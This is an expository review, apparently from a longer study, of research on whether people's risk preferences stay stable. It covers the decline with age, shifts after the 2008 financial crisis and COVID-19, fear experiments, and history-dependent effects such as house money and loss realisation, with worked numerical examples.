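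Fitting a model of choice can yield a more reliable measure of risk preference than counting risky choices. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, a risk parameter fitted to people's choices had an average correlation between visits of 0.57 for healthy participants and 0.54 for people with depression. The groups were small, but these figures are about twice the typical reliability of a choice task. Estimated stability also depends on which model is fitted. The Danes whom Harrison and colleagues retested looked much more stable under a model that allowed for distorted probabilities.

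Prospect theory assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually give losses more weight, and distort probabilities. An investor's aversion to losses could therefore change while their treatment of probabilities stayed the same, and a single penalty on variance could not separate the two. *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Lau, Yoo and Zhao, 2023) tests whether all these parameters are stable, using data from two repeated laboratory experiments. It estimates both the distribution of preferences in the population and the correlation within individuals over time with the same model, so a difference between the two results cannot come from a switch of models.

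### Measures that move in opposite directions

A stable score is useful only if it reflects the preference it is meant to measure. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures taken at the same time, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. The average was about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

Random error explains only part of this. If a choice task with a reliability of 0.25 and a question with a reliability of 0.61 measured the same preference, their scores would correlate at the square root of 0.25 × 0.61, or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues found much lower correlations, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in those correlations. Self-descriptions and choices probably measure partly different things, so an adviser cannot assume that a person with a stable questionnaire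 score will make stable choices.

*The Evolution of Risk Attitudes* (Eckel, Wilson and Yang, 2025) followed students who entered Rice University in Texas in 2016 through seven rounds, ending in summer 2021. The first round had 553 participants, and 150 took part in every round. The students rated their general willingness to take risks and, in most rounds, chose among lotteries for real money.

Men's choices in the lottery task became riskier by about 0.005 standard deviations a month, or 0.3 over five years, while women's barely changed. But self-described willingness to take risks in the survey fell by about 0.004 standard deviations a month, or 0.24 over five years. Whether the men appear to have become bolder or more cautious therefore depends on which measure an analyst uses.

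The pandemic cannot fully explain the difference, because the two measures had already diverged between the first two rounds, in 2016 and 2017–18. There is also little sign that dropouts distorted the result, since students who later left had started with similar scores to those who stayed, and the trends were much the same with everyone included. Practice might have contributed, because students who had seen the lottery task before may have become more comfortable with its riskier options. Whether the researchers found drift, and in which direction, depended on how they measured risk preferences.

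### Change over a lifetime

Over decades, the clearest pattern is a slow decline in people's stated willingness to take risks. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) uses a Dutch survey that ran from 1993 to 2011 and a German one with six rounds between 2004 and 2011. In both countries, willingness fell by about 0.023 standard deviations per year of age. The decline was roughly linear until about age 65 and slower afterwards.

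Ten years of ageing thus lowers average willingness to take risks by 0.23 standard deviations, about half the gap between men and women. Dohmen and colleagues estimate that a drop of this size would go with about 2.5% less investment in stocks and 6% less self-employment. At the same rate, average willingness would fall by less than 0.003 standard deviations over the six weeks of the Conv-FinRe experiment. Ageing is therefore a good reason to doubt that λ is constant over thirty years, but not over a month or a year.

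Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of age on risk preferences from the effects of birth year and calendar year. A 60-year-old surveyed in 2010 was born around 1950, so a difference from 40-year-olds in the same survey could reflect either age or the experiences of a generation. Following the same people keeps their birth year fixed, but they grow older as the calendar year advances, so a change could reflect either aging or events during those years.

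Dohmen and colleagues separated the effects by assuming that the calendar year affects willingness to take risks only through the state of the economy, which they measured by growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Growth rises and falls while age only rises, so a statistical model can separate their effects. If willingness had declined steadily at every age for some other reason, the method would wrongly attribute the decline to ageing. The result held when they used unemployment or stock returns instead of growth. It also held when they compared people only with their own earlier answers, although the decline among the Dutch was smaller.

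Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, used the same German survey to study individuals as well as averages. Among 44,076 respondents, rank order was moderately stable and willingness to take risks typically fell with age, but the change varied considerably between people and areas of life. People whose willingness changed in one area tended to change in others, and some of these changes accompanied changes in personality. At least part of the individual variation therefore seems real, because random errors would not produce consistent patterns across questions. An adviser who lowered every client's risk level by 0.023 standard deviations a year would be wrong about many of them.

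*Stability of Risk Preference* (Sahm, 2007) tracked older Americans' answers to questions about hypothetical jobs. One job guaranteed their current income for life, while the other had an equal chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. The interviewer then offered a bigger or smaller possible cut, depending on the answer. The data contain 18,625 responses from 12,003 people aged 45 to 70, collected between 1992 and 2002.

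Nearly half of the people who answered more than once changed their answer. Even so, Sahm found that lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation in risk tolerance that her model could link to measured circumstances. Risk tolerance declined modestly with age and rose when the economy improved, but losing a job or receiving a serious diagnosis had little effect. She also found lasting differences that no measured circumstance explained, and their variance was twice that of the differences that circumstances did explain. When these are included, change over time accounts for only about 9% of the estimated variation in risk tolerance.

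This is good evidence for lasting differences between people, but weaker evidence that each person's preferences are constant. Sahm's model treats any change unrelated to a measured circumstance as response error, even if a respondent did become more cautious for a reason the survey didn't cover. She acknowledges that this probably understates short-lived shifts in preference.

### Lifetime experience and beliefs about markets

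People's experience of markets may also have a lasting effect on their risk preferences. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare Americans who had lived through different stock returns. People who had experienced low returns reported less willingness to take financial risks and were less likely to own stocks. Returns in recent years mattered most, but earlier returns still mattered. Dohmen and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence that generations differ, since people who lived through the Great Depression were less willing to take financial risks than those who had not.

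The effect may reflect a change in expectations rather than in risk preference. Malmendier and Nagel found that people with worse experiences were also more pessimistic about future stock returns, which would lead them to hold fewer stocks even if they were no more risk averse than others. The investor in the earlier example has a risk aversion, θ, of 3. She puts half of her savings in the stock fund when she expects stocks to return 6 percentage points more than a safe account. If years of poor returns lower her forecast to 4 points, she puts in only a third. An analyst who still assumes 6 points would infer a θ of 0.06 / (0.333 × 0.04) = 4.5 and wrongly conclude that she had become much more risk averse.

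Sahm's questions partly avoid this problem because they state the odds and the payoffs. Pessimism about the stock market should not affect a choice between two jobs with known odds, yet her respondents still took more risk when the economy was doing well. So beliefs may not be the whole explanation, although gloomy people might not believe the stated odds.

The difficulty is greater when researchers can observe only behaviour. In *The Yeoman's Portfolio*, Levin and Vidart (2026) inferred the risk aversion of American farmers from the crops they planted between 1889 and 1929, treating farmland as a portfolio of safe and risky crops. Risk aversion in the median county rose until 1909, during a period of economic turmoil, and fell during the 1910s and 1920s, when high wartime prices encouraged speculation.

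Levin and Vidart had to assume what the farmers expected, so they used estimated crop revenues over the preceding decade. A farmer who thought the wartime boom would continue would have planted more of the risky crops than those past revenues justified, and so would have appeared less risk-averse. Most of the estimates are also for counties, whose farmers changed over the forty years. Even so, counties with higher estimated risk aversion had fewer mortgaged farms and were slower to buy tractors, which suggests that the estimates capture something real about risk-taking. But they do not show that individual farmers' tastes changed.

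### Detecting change in one person

Surveys can detect slow change because they average over thousands of people. It is much harder to see in one investor's choices. With a reliability of 0.25, error makes up 75% of the variance in a choice-task score. Suppose an analyst compares the average of n sessions now with the average of n sessions ten years later. The standard deviation of the error in that comparison is

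√(2 × 0.75 / n)

With one session at each end of a decade, the error in the measured change is 1.22 standard deviations, more than five times the 0.23 that ten years of ageing would typically produce. The analyst would need about 113 sessions at each end for the expected change to be twice as large as the error. For a change of a full standard deviation, six sessions at each end would meet the same standard.

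An ordinary investment record could show a large shift in one person's risk preferences if it contained the equivalent of several sessions before and after the shift. The typical change with ageing would be too small to distinguish from noise, so failing to find drift in one person's record is weak evidence that there was none. To estimate slow change, an adviser has to use the population trend as a rough starting point and ask the client directly.

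## Whether attitudes to risk change in crises

A crisis might change people's attitudes to risk enough for the shift to show in an ordinary investment record. Many investors sell when markets crash. They may have become more averse to risk, but they may also have become poorer, less sure of their jobs or more pessimistic about stocks. To separate these explanations, researchers have offered people gambles with known odds before and after a crisis, or tried to frighten people in a laboratory.

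### Italian investors in 2007 and 2009

In summer 2007, a large Italian bank surveyed its clients about their finances and their attitude to risk. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and stock prices fell until early 2009. For *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2017), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales had interviewers phone the same clients in June 2009 and repeat the questions on risk. The 666 who answered again had shown much the same attitude to risk in 2007 as those who did not, and the two groups held similar portfolios in both years.

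In the first question, clients chose the mix of risk and return they wanted from investments, with four options ranging from a very high return at very high risk to a low return at no risk. In the second, the interviewer described a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. The client could instead leave by a service door with a guaranteed sum. The interviewer first offered €100 and raised the offer until the client accepted. The gamble is worth €5,000 on average, so a client who accepted €4,000 gave up €1,000 in expected winnings, called the risk premium, to avoid it.

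| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who wanted no financial risk | 16% | 43% |
| Median risk premium | €1,000 | €3,500 |
| Mean risk premium | €792 | €2,215 |

The paper's introduction puts the 2009 premium at €2,500, but its tables give that figure as the median change in individual clients' premiums. The median client would have accepted €4,000 in 2007 and €1,500 in 2009. This fall is large in money but only two steps on the interviewer's list of offers. The premium rose for 55% of clients, stayed the same for 18% and fell for 27%.

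The bank's records suggest that the answers were somewhat related to behaviour. Among clients who held risky assets, those who had become more cautious on the first question sold an average of 5.2% of their assets a month between October 2008 and April 2009, compared with 2.1% for the others. Before Lehman collapsed, both groups had been selling about 2% a month. But the difference after the collapse was only weakly significant (p = 0.09), and it was not significant when clients were grouped by their responses to the gamble instead.

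Neither question measures an individual well. If both captured the same attitude reliably, their answers would agree closely, but the correlation between them was 0.11 in 2007 and 0.16 in 2009. Changes in the two answers had a correlation of only 0.12. The gamble also agrees poorly with itself over time, as its published standard deviations show:

retest correlation = (3,248² + 2,815² − 3,994²) / (2 × 3,248 × 2,815) = 0.14

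The first two figures are the standard deviations, in euros, of the premium in 2007 and 2009, and the third is the standard deviation of the change. The same calculation gives 0.38 for the first question. A client's 2007 premium therefore predicted their 2009 premium very poorly.

Random errors mostly cancel when answers are averaged over 666 people. The standard error of the mean change is 3,994 / √666, or about €155, so chance cannot explain a rise of €1,423. The survey is strong evidence that the average answer changed, but it cannot reliably identify which clients changed.

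Errors that push everyone's answers in the same direction do not average out. Both questions were hypothetical, and clients may have thought in June 2009 that refusing risk was the sensible thing to tell their bank. The second interview was also a 12-minute phone call with far fewer questions than the first. There was no comparison group, because the crisis affected the whole country. A survey of British brokerage customers found no change in stated attitudes, but Guiso and colleagues point out that it began in September 2008, when the crisis was already under way.

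Two interviews cannot show whether the clients' caution was temporary or permanent, or which kind of risk they had come to dislike. A single gamble has no price path, so a higher premium could reflect a higher volatility sensitivity (λ), a higher drawdown sensitivity (γ) or both.

### Wealth, income, beliefs or fear

Guiso and colleagues tested four explanations for the change. The most common in economics is a fall in wealth, because in many models people become less willing to gamble as they become poorer. But the size of a client's losses did not predict the change in either answer after controlling for age, sex, education and the 2007 answer. Among the 295 clients who lost nothing on their investments, the mean premium rose from €649 to €2,260, about as much as among the other clients. House prices had risen in all but one of the local markets, so falling property values are an unlikely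 cause. Some clients may have lost money held elsewhere, but the premium also rose, from €757 to €2,382, among 184 clients who kept all their financial wealth at the bank.

The second explanation is expected income. A worker who might lose her job has a reason to avoid other risks, because she already carries one she cannot avoid, which economists call background risk. In June 2009, Italian government employees and pensioners had unusually secure incomes, so their answers should have changed less if worries about income were the cause. Among clients without investment losses, the mean premium rose by about €1,580 for government employees and €1,590 for everyone else. It rose by about €2,115 for pensioners and €1,375 for those who had not retired, although that difference was not statistically significant. Some of these groups had fewer than 100 members, so a modest effect of income could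 have gone unnoticed.

Clients might also have become more cautious because they thought bad outcomes were more likely. Their average forecast for the stock market's return over the next year fell from 7.3% to 4.5%. But the clients whose forecasts fell most were not the ones whose risk aversion rose most, and the gamble had known odds that did not depend on the stock market. However, 27% of the clients who gave a forecast in 2007 refused to give one in 2009. These clients had become more cautious than others on the first question, which did not state the odds, but not on the gamble. Uncertainty about markets may therefore explain part of the rise from 16% to 43%, but it does not explain the higher premium.

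Guiso and colleagues had not measured fear in the survey, so they arrived at it as an explanation by eliminating others. Television pictures of staff leaving failed banks, or conversations with friends who had lost money, could frighten someone whose own savings were safe. The researchers then tested whether fear could change attitudes to risk by a similar amount.

### Frightening people in a laboratory

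In March 2011, 249 students at Northwestern University answered the same two questions, with dollars in place of euros. About half, chosen at random, first watched a five-minute scene from the horror film *Hostel* in which a young man is tortured in a basement. The clip contained no information about the economy and did not change anyone's wealth. The mean risk premium was $3,198 for students who saw it and $2,526 for those who did not.

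In the second half of the experiment, students also rated how much they liked horror films. Among those who disliked them, the premium was $2,124 without the clip and $3,256 with it. Among the others, it was $2,435 without the clip and $2,437 with it. One would expect this pattern if fear caused the change, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the clip, so the clip may have affected their ratings. Guiso and colleagues excluded 27 students who stopped watching within the first minute. Equally squeamish students remained in the group that wasn't shown the clip, so the two groups were no longer perfectly comparable.

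The film raised the mean premium by a little under half as much as the crisis did. The experiment shows that fear can change answers to these questions within minutes. The Italian clients, however, gave their second answers nine months after Lehman collapsed, and the experiment did not test whether fear can last that long. It also did not establish whether fear makes people dislike a given loss more or pay more attention to the chance of losing. An analyst who fits a single risk parameter would find a higher value in either case.

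Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, used a scenario closer to investing. Countercyclical risk aversion is greater in a bust than in a boom. At a trade fair, finance professionals filled in a survey that included an invented chart of asset prices. Half of them saw a boom and half saw a crash, and they answered questions about how they would invest in those conditions. Each then received 200 Swiss francs (about $220) and decided how much to put into a risky asset with known odds and a positive expected return.

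The boom group invested 58% of the money and the crash group 45%. If the amount invested is inversely proportional to risk aversion, θ, as in the earlier portfolio example, then θ was 29% higher in the crash group. The crash group also reported more fear, and more fearful participants invested less. When the odds were unknown, the crash group invested 17% less than the boom group, though the groups had similar expectations. Experienced professionals reacted at least as strongly as the others.

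Because Cohn and colleagues assigned the scenarios at random and everyone faced the same gamble, differences in wealth, job security or forecasts cannot explain the result. But no group saw a neutral chart, so the boom may have made people bolder rather than the crash making them more cautious. Cohn and colleagues therefore tested fear directly in a second experiment, in which participants made some investments under the threat of painful electric shocks and others under the threat of mild ones. Participants took less risk when they expected pain, and this effect came from the expectation rather than the shock itself.

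A later test with students, reported in König-Kersting and Trautmann's *Countercyclical risk aversion* (2018), did not reproduce the effect of the charts. The boom and crash scenarios made no difference to how much students invested and produced no consistent emotional reaction. If the students were not frightened, their choices are a poor test of what fear does. An invented chart may mean little to someone who has never managed money through a crash. But students who reported more fear did not invest less either, which also counts against the idea that fear makes people take less risk. König-Kersting and Trautmann suggest that finance professionals may differ from other people, and warn against generalising from experiments on one kind of participant.

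The evidence that fear changes attitudes to risk is thus stronger when the threat is vivid, as with the film and the electric shocks, than when people only think about a falling market. A real crash may be vivid enough to have this effect, as Cohn and colleagues argue, but experimenters cannot randomly assign people to experience one.

### What the pandemic studies found

Several teams that had measured people's risk preferences shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic studied whether those preferences changed during it, and their results conflict. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Robustness of Preferences during a Crisis*, list studies in which people became more averse to risk, less averse, or neither. In one of them, Aksoy and colleagues found that American online workers took more risk in an investment task but less when choosing from lists of gambles. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic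 lockdown affect risk attitudes?* calls the evidence inconclusive, although most of the studies it covers found a significant change.

Four studies show how much of the disagreement comes from method. Bokern and colleagues found no clear change among Dutch adults, and *On the stability of risk and time preferences amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2021) found no clear change among Greek students. *Subjective beliefs and economic preferences during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2022) found that American students became more averse to risk. This was a different team from the one that retested the Danes. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) reported that risk aversion in the Netherlands changed from day to day.

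| Study | Participants | Measured before the pandemic? | Same people measured again? | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drichoutis and Nayga | 495 students in Athens | Yes, from 2019 | 387 of them | No change found |
| Bokern and colleagues | 1,035 Dutch adults | Just before the first lockdown | No | No change found |
| Harrison and colleagues | 598 students in Atlanta | Yes, in 2019 | Not during the pandemic | Rose in one of two models |
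| Goossens and Knoef | 2,020 Dutch adults | No | 246 of them | Small daily changes |

Of the four studies, only Drichoutis and Nayga's followed most of its participants from before the pandemic into it. Students chose between pairs of lotteries in early 2019, in early 2020 and between March and May 2020, when Greece was under curfew and then reopening. Their estimated risk aversion did not differ significantly between these periods, or before and after events such as the first death and the start of the curfew. The result was the same for the 126 students who took part all three times. The payments averaged only €4.40, and Drichoutis and Nayga acknowledge that students could shield themselves from the virus more easily than many workers.

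Bokern and colleagues measured risk attitudes in a broader population, with different people in each of four rounds between February 2020 and April 2021. One task offered nine choices between a lottery and a certain payment. The average number of safe choices was 6.6 before the first lockdown and 6.5, 6.3 and 6.1 in the later rounds, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The Dutch study found no significant change in the April 2020 round, but it could have missed a small one. The difference from the first round was −0.04 safe choices, with a standard error of 0.30, so the 95% interval extends to about 0.55 more safe choices, roughly a fifth of the standard deviation between people. Among the Italian bank clients, the mean risk premium rose by 0.44 standard deviations. A shift of that size would probably have been visible in the Dutch data, though about 40% of the participants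 chose the safe option every time, so their answers could not have shown any further increase in caution.

In every Dutch round that asked, about two thirds or more of those who answered said the pandemic had not changed their financial situation. By April 2021, more of them said it had improved than said it had worsened. This may explain why the pandemic changed financial choices less than the banking crisis did, although Italians who lost nothing in the banking crisis also became more cautious.

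Harrison and colleagues' result depends on the model. Under expected utility theory, their American students' risk aversion did not change. The other model, rank-dependent utility, allows for people distorting probabilities, as one of the Danish analyses did. For example, someone might treat a 10% chance of a prize as a 20% chance, which makes gambling more attractive. Under this model, according to the summary in *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the students went from roughly risk neutral before the pandemic to risk averse during it. They had been optimistic about probabilities in general, but became pessimistic about some of them.

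Harrison and colleagues consider the rise in the students' risk premium consistent with greater background risk. If that is the cause, the students' preferences may be stable in the sense that they follow a fixed rule of being more careful with small gambles when the rest of life becomes more dangerous. The study is also hard to classify as finding a change or no change. Bokern and colleagues list it among those that found no change in risk preferences, but in their more detailed review they report that the risk premium increased.

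### Daily changes in the Netherlands

Goossens and Knoef surveyed Dutch people aged 40 to 70 each day from 2 to 31 March 2020 and from 7 to 29 December. Participants decided 20 times how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The interest on the later payment varied, and in some decisions there was only a 50% or 75% chance of receiving it. Goossens and Knoef then used a model to estimate each person's coefficient of relative risk aversion, which plays the same role as θ in the earlier portfolio example.

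They compared these estimates with the daily growth in COVID-19 hospital admissions, which Dutch news programmes and phone alerts reported. Growth averaged 16% a day, with a standard deviation of 36.5 percentage points. A two-standard-deviation increase in growth was associated with a rise in the median coefficient from 1.687 to 1.774.

The rise of 0.087 is small compared with the differences between people. A quarter of the estimates were below 1.276 and a quarter were above 2.343, so the rise is about 8% of the distance between those two values. If an investor with a coefficient of 1.687 holds half of her savings in stocks, she would hold 47.5% with the same forecast and a coefficient of 1.774. Investors at the two quartiles, again with the same forecast, would hold 66% and 36%. An adviser would usually make a far larger error by using another client's coefficient than by ignoring the day's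 hospital figures.

The paper's reported sample of 2,266 individuals appears to count 246 people twice, since 2,020 people answered in March and 246 of them answered again in December. Nobody took the survey every day, so the daily figures mostly compare people who answered on a bad day with other people who answered on a better one. If more cautious people tended to answer on certain days, the median would have changed even if everyone's preferences stayed constant.

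Goossens and Knoef checked for this by separating changes within a person from differences between people. The estimated effect was similar within people (0.091 per 100 percentage points of growth) and between people (0.121), but the within-person estimate was based on few repeat answers and was not statistically significant (t = 0.92). The study therefore provides no clear evidence that any one person's risk aversion changed with the hospital figures.

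The effective sample is also smaller than the 2,266 answers suggest, because they cover only 53 days and everyone who answered on the same day faced the same national figure. The reported standard errors account for two answers by the same person, but not for other influences shared by everyone on a given day. In a simpler comparison of daily values in March, the correlation between risk aversion and hospital growth was 0.35, with a p-value of 0.06.

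The result for risk aversion also depends on how the analysis is set up. It was no longer significant when Goossens and Knoef controlled only for sex, age, the month and the day of the week, or when their model used monthly instead of yearly income. Growth in local hospital admissions had no significant effect. Goossens and Knoef argue that this fits their explanation, because the daily news reported national figures.

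Two simpler measures, a question about willingness to risk losing money and a choice among six gambles, showed no connection with hospital growth. Goossens and Knoef suggest that these measures were too coarse. That is plausible for the gambles, since anyone with a coefficient between 1.16 and 3.46 should choose the same one, and a change of 0.087 would rarely move a person out of that range. But the estimated coefficient had almost no correlation with either measure (about −0.01 for each). The estimate depends largely on how people respond to interest rates, so it may reflect their willingness to postpone a payment more than their willingness to gamble.

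The evidence that fear caused the daily changes is indirect. Participants reported more fear in August 2020 than in the summers of 2019 and 2021, but Goossens and Knoef had no daily measure of it. In *Fear of COVID-19 changes economic preferences*, Alsharawy, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured fear and preferences at the same time, in three samples of American online workers taken two weeks apart. Fear of the pandemic explained the differences in preferences over time and between regions. However, each sample contained different people, so the more fearful ones may already have been more cautious before the pandemic.

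### How averages can hide daily changes

Goossens and Knoef found almost identical medians in their two rounds, 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December. This does not contradict their daily result. They linked risk aversion to the growth in admissions, not to the number of patients, and growth was similar in the two months: it averaged 16.3% a day among the March answers and 13.4% among the December answers. The main estimate is an increase of 0.119 in the coefficient for every 100 percentage points of growth, so the predicted difference between the rounds is

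0.119 × (0.163 − 0.134) = 0.003

Daily growth in admissions ranged from −53% to +144%. The same estimate predicts a median coefficient of about 1.61 on the day with the lowest growth and 1.84 on the day with the highest. Each month had days of fast growth and days when admissions fell, so the highs and lows largely cancelled out.

The equal medians are not evidence for the daily effect either, because the two rounds would also have matched if hospital news had no influence. They also do not show that the pandemic left preferences unchanged. Both rounds took place after it had reached the Netherlands, so a lasting increase in caution before March would have raised both medians equally.

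The study by Bokern and colleagues has an earlier baseline, but it could not have detected an effect as small as the daily one. If the estimated coefficients were normally distributed, a rise of 0.087 would be about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the Dutch comparison could have missed a change twice that size. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they make a large, lasting shift among Dutch adults unlikely, but small or brief shifts are still possible.

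### Whether the change outlasts the crisis

Researchers have to measure risk preferences again after a crisis to tell whether they vary with conditions or have shifted lastingly. Guiso and colleagues could not do this in Italy because the euro crisis began soon after their second round of interviews. They thought the change might last, citing the caution of Americans who had lived through the Great Depression.

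Of the pandemic studies, a French one by Gassmann and colleagues, summarised by Bokern and colleagues, comes closest to an answer. Students were less averse to risk during the first lockdown than a similar group had been several years earlier. After the lockdown, risk aversion rose again but did not reach its original level. The Italian study found a change in the opposite direction. Drichoutis and Nayga also caution that participants had only a 1% chance of receiving any money for their choices.

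Natural disasters have had equally mixed effects. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) review several studies of them in an earlier version of their paper. Hanaoka and colleagues found that men who experienced stronger shaking in Japan's 2011 earthquake became more willing to take risks, and the difference was still there five years later. Women's preferences did not change. In Thailand, however, Cassar and colleagues found that the 2004 tsunami led to large and lasting increases in risk aversion. An adviser therefore cannot assume that a disaster will make a client more cautious, or that any change will fade.

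Beine and colleagues studied two large earthquakes near Tirana, in Albania. People became more averse to risk after the first, and the second added to the effect. This suggests that their preference did not just switch between a calm value and a crisis value, because the second earthquake would then have brought back the same degree of caution, not a greater one. A person's risk preference may therefore depend on how many crises they have lived through, as well as on whether one is happening now.

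## Whether past gains and losses change later choices

A crisis affects millions of investors at once, but each investor also has their own record of gains and losses. History dependence means that a person's willingness to take risk depends on that record. Two investors with the same tastes, savings and available stocks could then choose differently because one has gained money and the other has lost it.

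Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described two such patterns in 1990. In the house-money effect, people are more willing to gamble after a gain, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino. In the break-even effect, people are more willing to gamble after a loss if the gamble could return them to where they started.

Studies disagree about how past gains and losses affect risk-taking. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, list studies in which people took more risk after losing and others in which they took less, and the evidence on gains is just as divided. A meta-analysis of 36 studies, *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (2025), also describes earlier results on the house-money effect as inconsistent.

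### Realised and paper results

Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the response to a loss depends on whether the loss is final. If a stock falls from $100 to $70, the investor has a paper loss while holding it, because the price could recover. Selling the stock realises the loss. Imas defined realisation as the movement of money from one account to another. He found that people took less risk after a realised loss and more after a paper loss of the same size.

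Merkle and colleagues repeated his main experiment with 203 participants, who could stake up to €2 on the throw of a die in each of four rounds. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, and the other five paid nothing. A euro staked therefore returned €1.17 on average, but a participant who bet every time had a 58% chance of losing all of the first three rounds. After the third round, the experimenters settled up with one group but not the other. They then compared what the two groups staked in the fourth round.

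Merkle and colleagues found that participants with paper losses staked 16 cents more on average than those with realised losses, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Imas's original experiment, the difference was 38 cents. Merkle and colleagues also found that people bet less after a realised loss, but they did not find that people bet more after a paper loss.

The result was clearer for gains, which Imas had not analysed. Participants staked 22 cents more after a paper gain than after a realised one, and the difference was significant. They almost never staked more than they had won, which fits the idea of gambling with the house's money. When Merkle and colleagues pooled their data with Imas's, the effect of realisation was strong for gains and losses together (p < 0.001).

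The shape of the gamble also matters. The die game is positively skewed, so it offers a small chance of a large gain. Someone who has lost €2 three times can recover the €6 with a €1 stake if the right number comes up. In a game that doubled the stake half the time, the maximum stake of €2 could win back only €2. In two further experiments with 304 participants, Merkle and colleagues used symmetric and negatively skewed lotteries and found no significant effect of realisation. They point out that most stocks and funds are less positively skewed than the die game, or not positively skewed at all, so the die game result may not carry over to an ordinary portfolio.

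### Evidence from betting records

A laboratory session lasts about an hour and involves a few euros. *History-Dependent Risk Preferences* (Andrikogiannopoulou, Papakonstantinou and Cornelli, 2020) instead uses trading data from a sports wagering market, with a long record of each person's bets.

In a betting market, an analyst can work out what each gamble offered, because bookmakers publish the payoffs and their odds give a reasonable estimate of the chances. The analyst therefore has to guess much less about what a bettor expected than about what an investor expected from a stock. Suppose someone places two independent €10 bets in one day, each with a one-in-three chance of returning €30. The day then has three possible results: a gain of €40 with probability 1/9, a gain of €10 with probability 4/9, and a loss of €20 with probability 4/9.

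Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues found that risk preferences differed between bettors and depended on each bettor's earlier results. Comparing bettors with one another could not establish the effect of earlier results, because people who habitually bet large sums have larger past gains and losses as well as larger current stakes, even if their results never influence them. To separate this habit from the effect of earlier results, an analyst has to follow the same people over time, which a long panel allows.

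### A reference point that adjusts slowly

Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues estimated these preferences with a model based on prospect theory. The first component is a value function, which converts a gain or loss of x euros into a subjective value:

v(x) = xᵃ for a gain, and v(x) = −b(−x)ᵃ for a loss

If a is below 1, each additional euro matters less than the one before. If b is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The bettors' value functions were only slightly curved, and their loss aversion was moderate.

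The second component is probability weighting, and these bettors gave too much weight to extreme outcomes.

The third component is the reference point. In the simplest version of prospect theory it moves to the person's current wealth after every result, so yesterday's win has no effect on today's choice. If it lags behind instead, past results still matter. The bettor carries over part of past results as a balance, z, and judges a new result x by its effect on that balance, as v(z + x). One way to write the updating rule is

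new balance = δ × (old balance + latest result)

where δ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the bettor starts afresh every time. At δ = 1 every past win and loss counts in full, however old it is.

Suppose two bettors each win €100 and then lose €60. The first has a decay factor of 0.9, so she carries over €90 of the win. After the loss she is still €30 ahead, so the loss feels like a smaller gain. The second has a decay factor of 0, so he carries over none of the win. He already sees his balance after the win as normal, and he feels the full €60 as a loss.

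This difference affects which bets they accept. Suppose both count losses double (b = 2), have no curvature (a = 1) and take probabilities at face value, and someone offers them a coin toss that wins €80 or loses €60. The second bettor always has a balance of zero and always refuses. The first bettor's choice depends on her history:

| Balance carried over | Value without the toss | Average value with the toss | Choice |
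|---|---|---|---|
| €0 (no history) | 0 | −20 | Refuse |
| €90 (after winning €100) | 90 | 100 | Accept |
| −€90 (after losing €100) | −180 | −160 | Accept |

After the win, even the worse outcome leaves her ahead, so loss aversion has no effect. After the loss, both outcomes leave her behind. Loss aversion doubles both the value of winning back €80 and the pain of losing another €60, so the toss is again worth taking. She is most cautious at a balance of zero, where the toss could put her on either side of the reference point. With these values, the model produces both a house-money effect and a break-even effect.

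Her willingness to take the toss also fades with time. If the decay applies daily and she places no further bets, the balance falls from €90 to €43 after seven days and €39 after eight. She accepts the toss only when the balance is above €40, so she would accept it on the seventh day and refuse it on the eighth, even though her loss aversion and decay factor have not changed. An analyst who fitted a fixed penalty on variance, with no term for past results, would have to treat one of the two choices as noise.

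Risk preferences here are constant in the sense that they follow a fixed rule, and the analyst can observe the rule's main input because a betting record contains every win and loss in the account. The analyst can calculate the balance for any δ and check whether it predicts the next bet. This check avoids a problem with Stigler and Becker's defence of stable tastes, which becomes circular when the circumstance that supposedly changed can't be observed. The calculation depends on the order of events, unlike the Conv-FinRe estimate.

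The calculation can still go wrong if people's mental accounts differ from the bookmaker's record. Someone who lost €100 at another bookmaker that morning may feel behind when the record shows a profit. Winnings also make a person richer, which can itself change how much they stake. If Imas is right, withdrawing money from the betting account should close the mental account and reset its balance to zero, even if that balance would otherwise have decayed slowly.

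### Disappointment and elation

Dillenberger and Rozen (2015), in *History-dependent risk attitude*, offer a rival account in which the attitude to risk itself changes. Their decision maker faces a gamble that resolves in stages and uses a threshold to classify each result as disappointing or elating. A small win can therefore be disappointing if much better results were possible. They show that their model is equivalent to two biases: the decision maker is more risk averse after disappointment than after elation, and early results have the greatest effect.

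In both accounts, a gain can make someone more willing to take risks, but they differ on losses. In the example above, a loss of €100 leads the first bettor to accept a toss she would otherwise refuse. In Dillenberger and Rozen's model, people are more cautious after a disappointing loss than after an elating win.

The theories also make different predictions about the order of results. Suppose one person wins €100 and then loses €100, while another loses first and then wins. With a decay factor of 0.9, the first ends with a balance of −€9 and the second with €9. Both balances are close to zero, so both people should be cautious. If early results matter most, as Dillenberger and Rozen propose, the person who won first should be noticeably bolder. Researchers could test these predictions against each other using a long record that dates each result.

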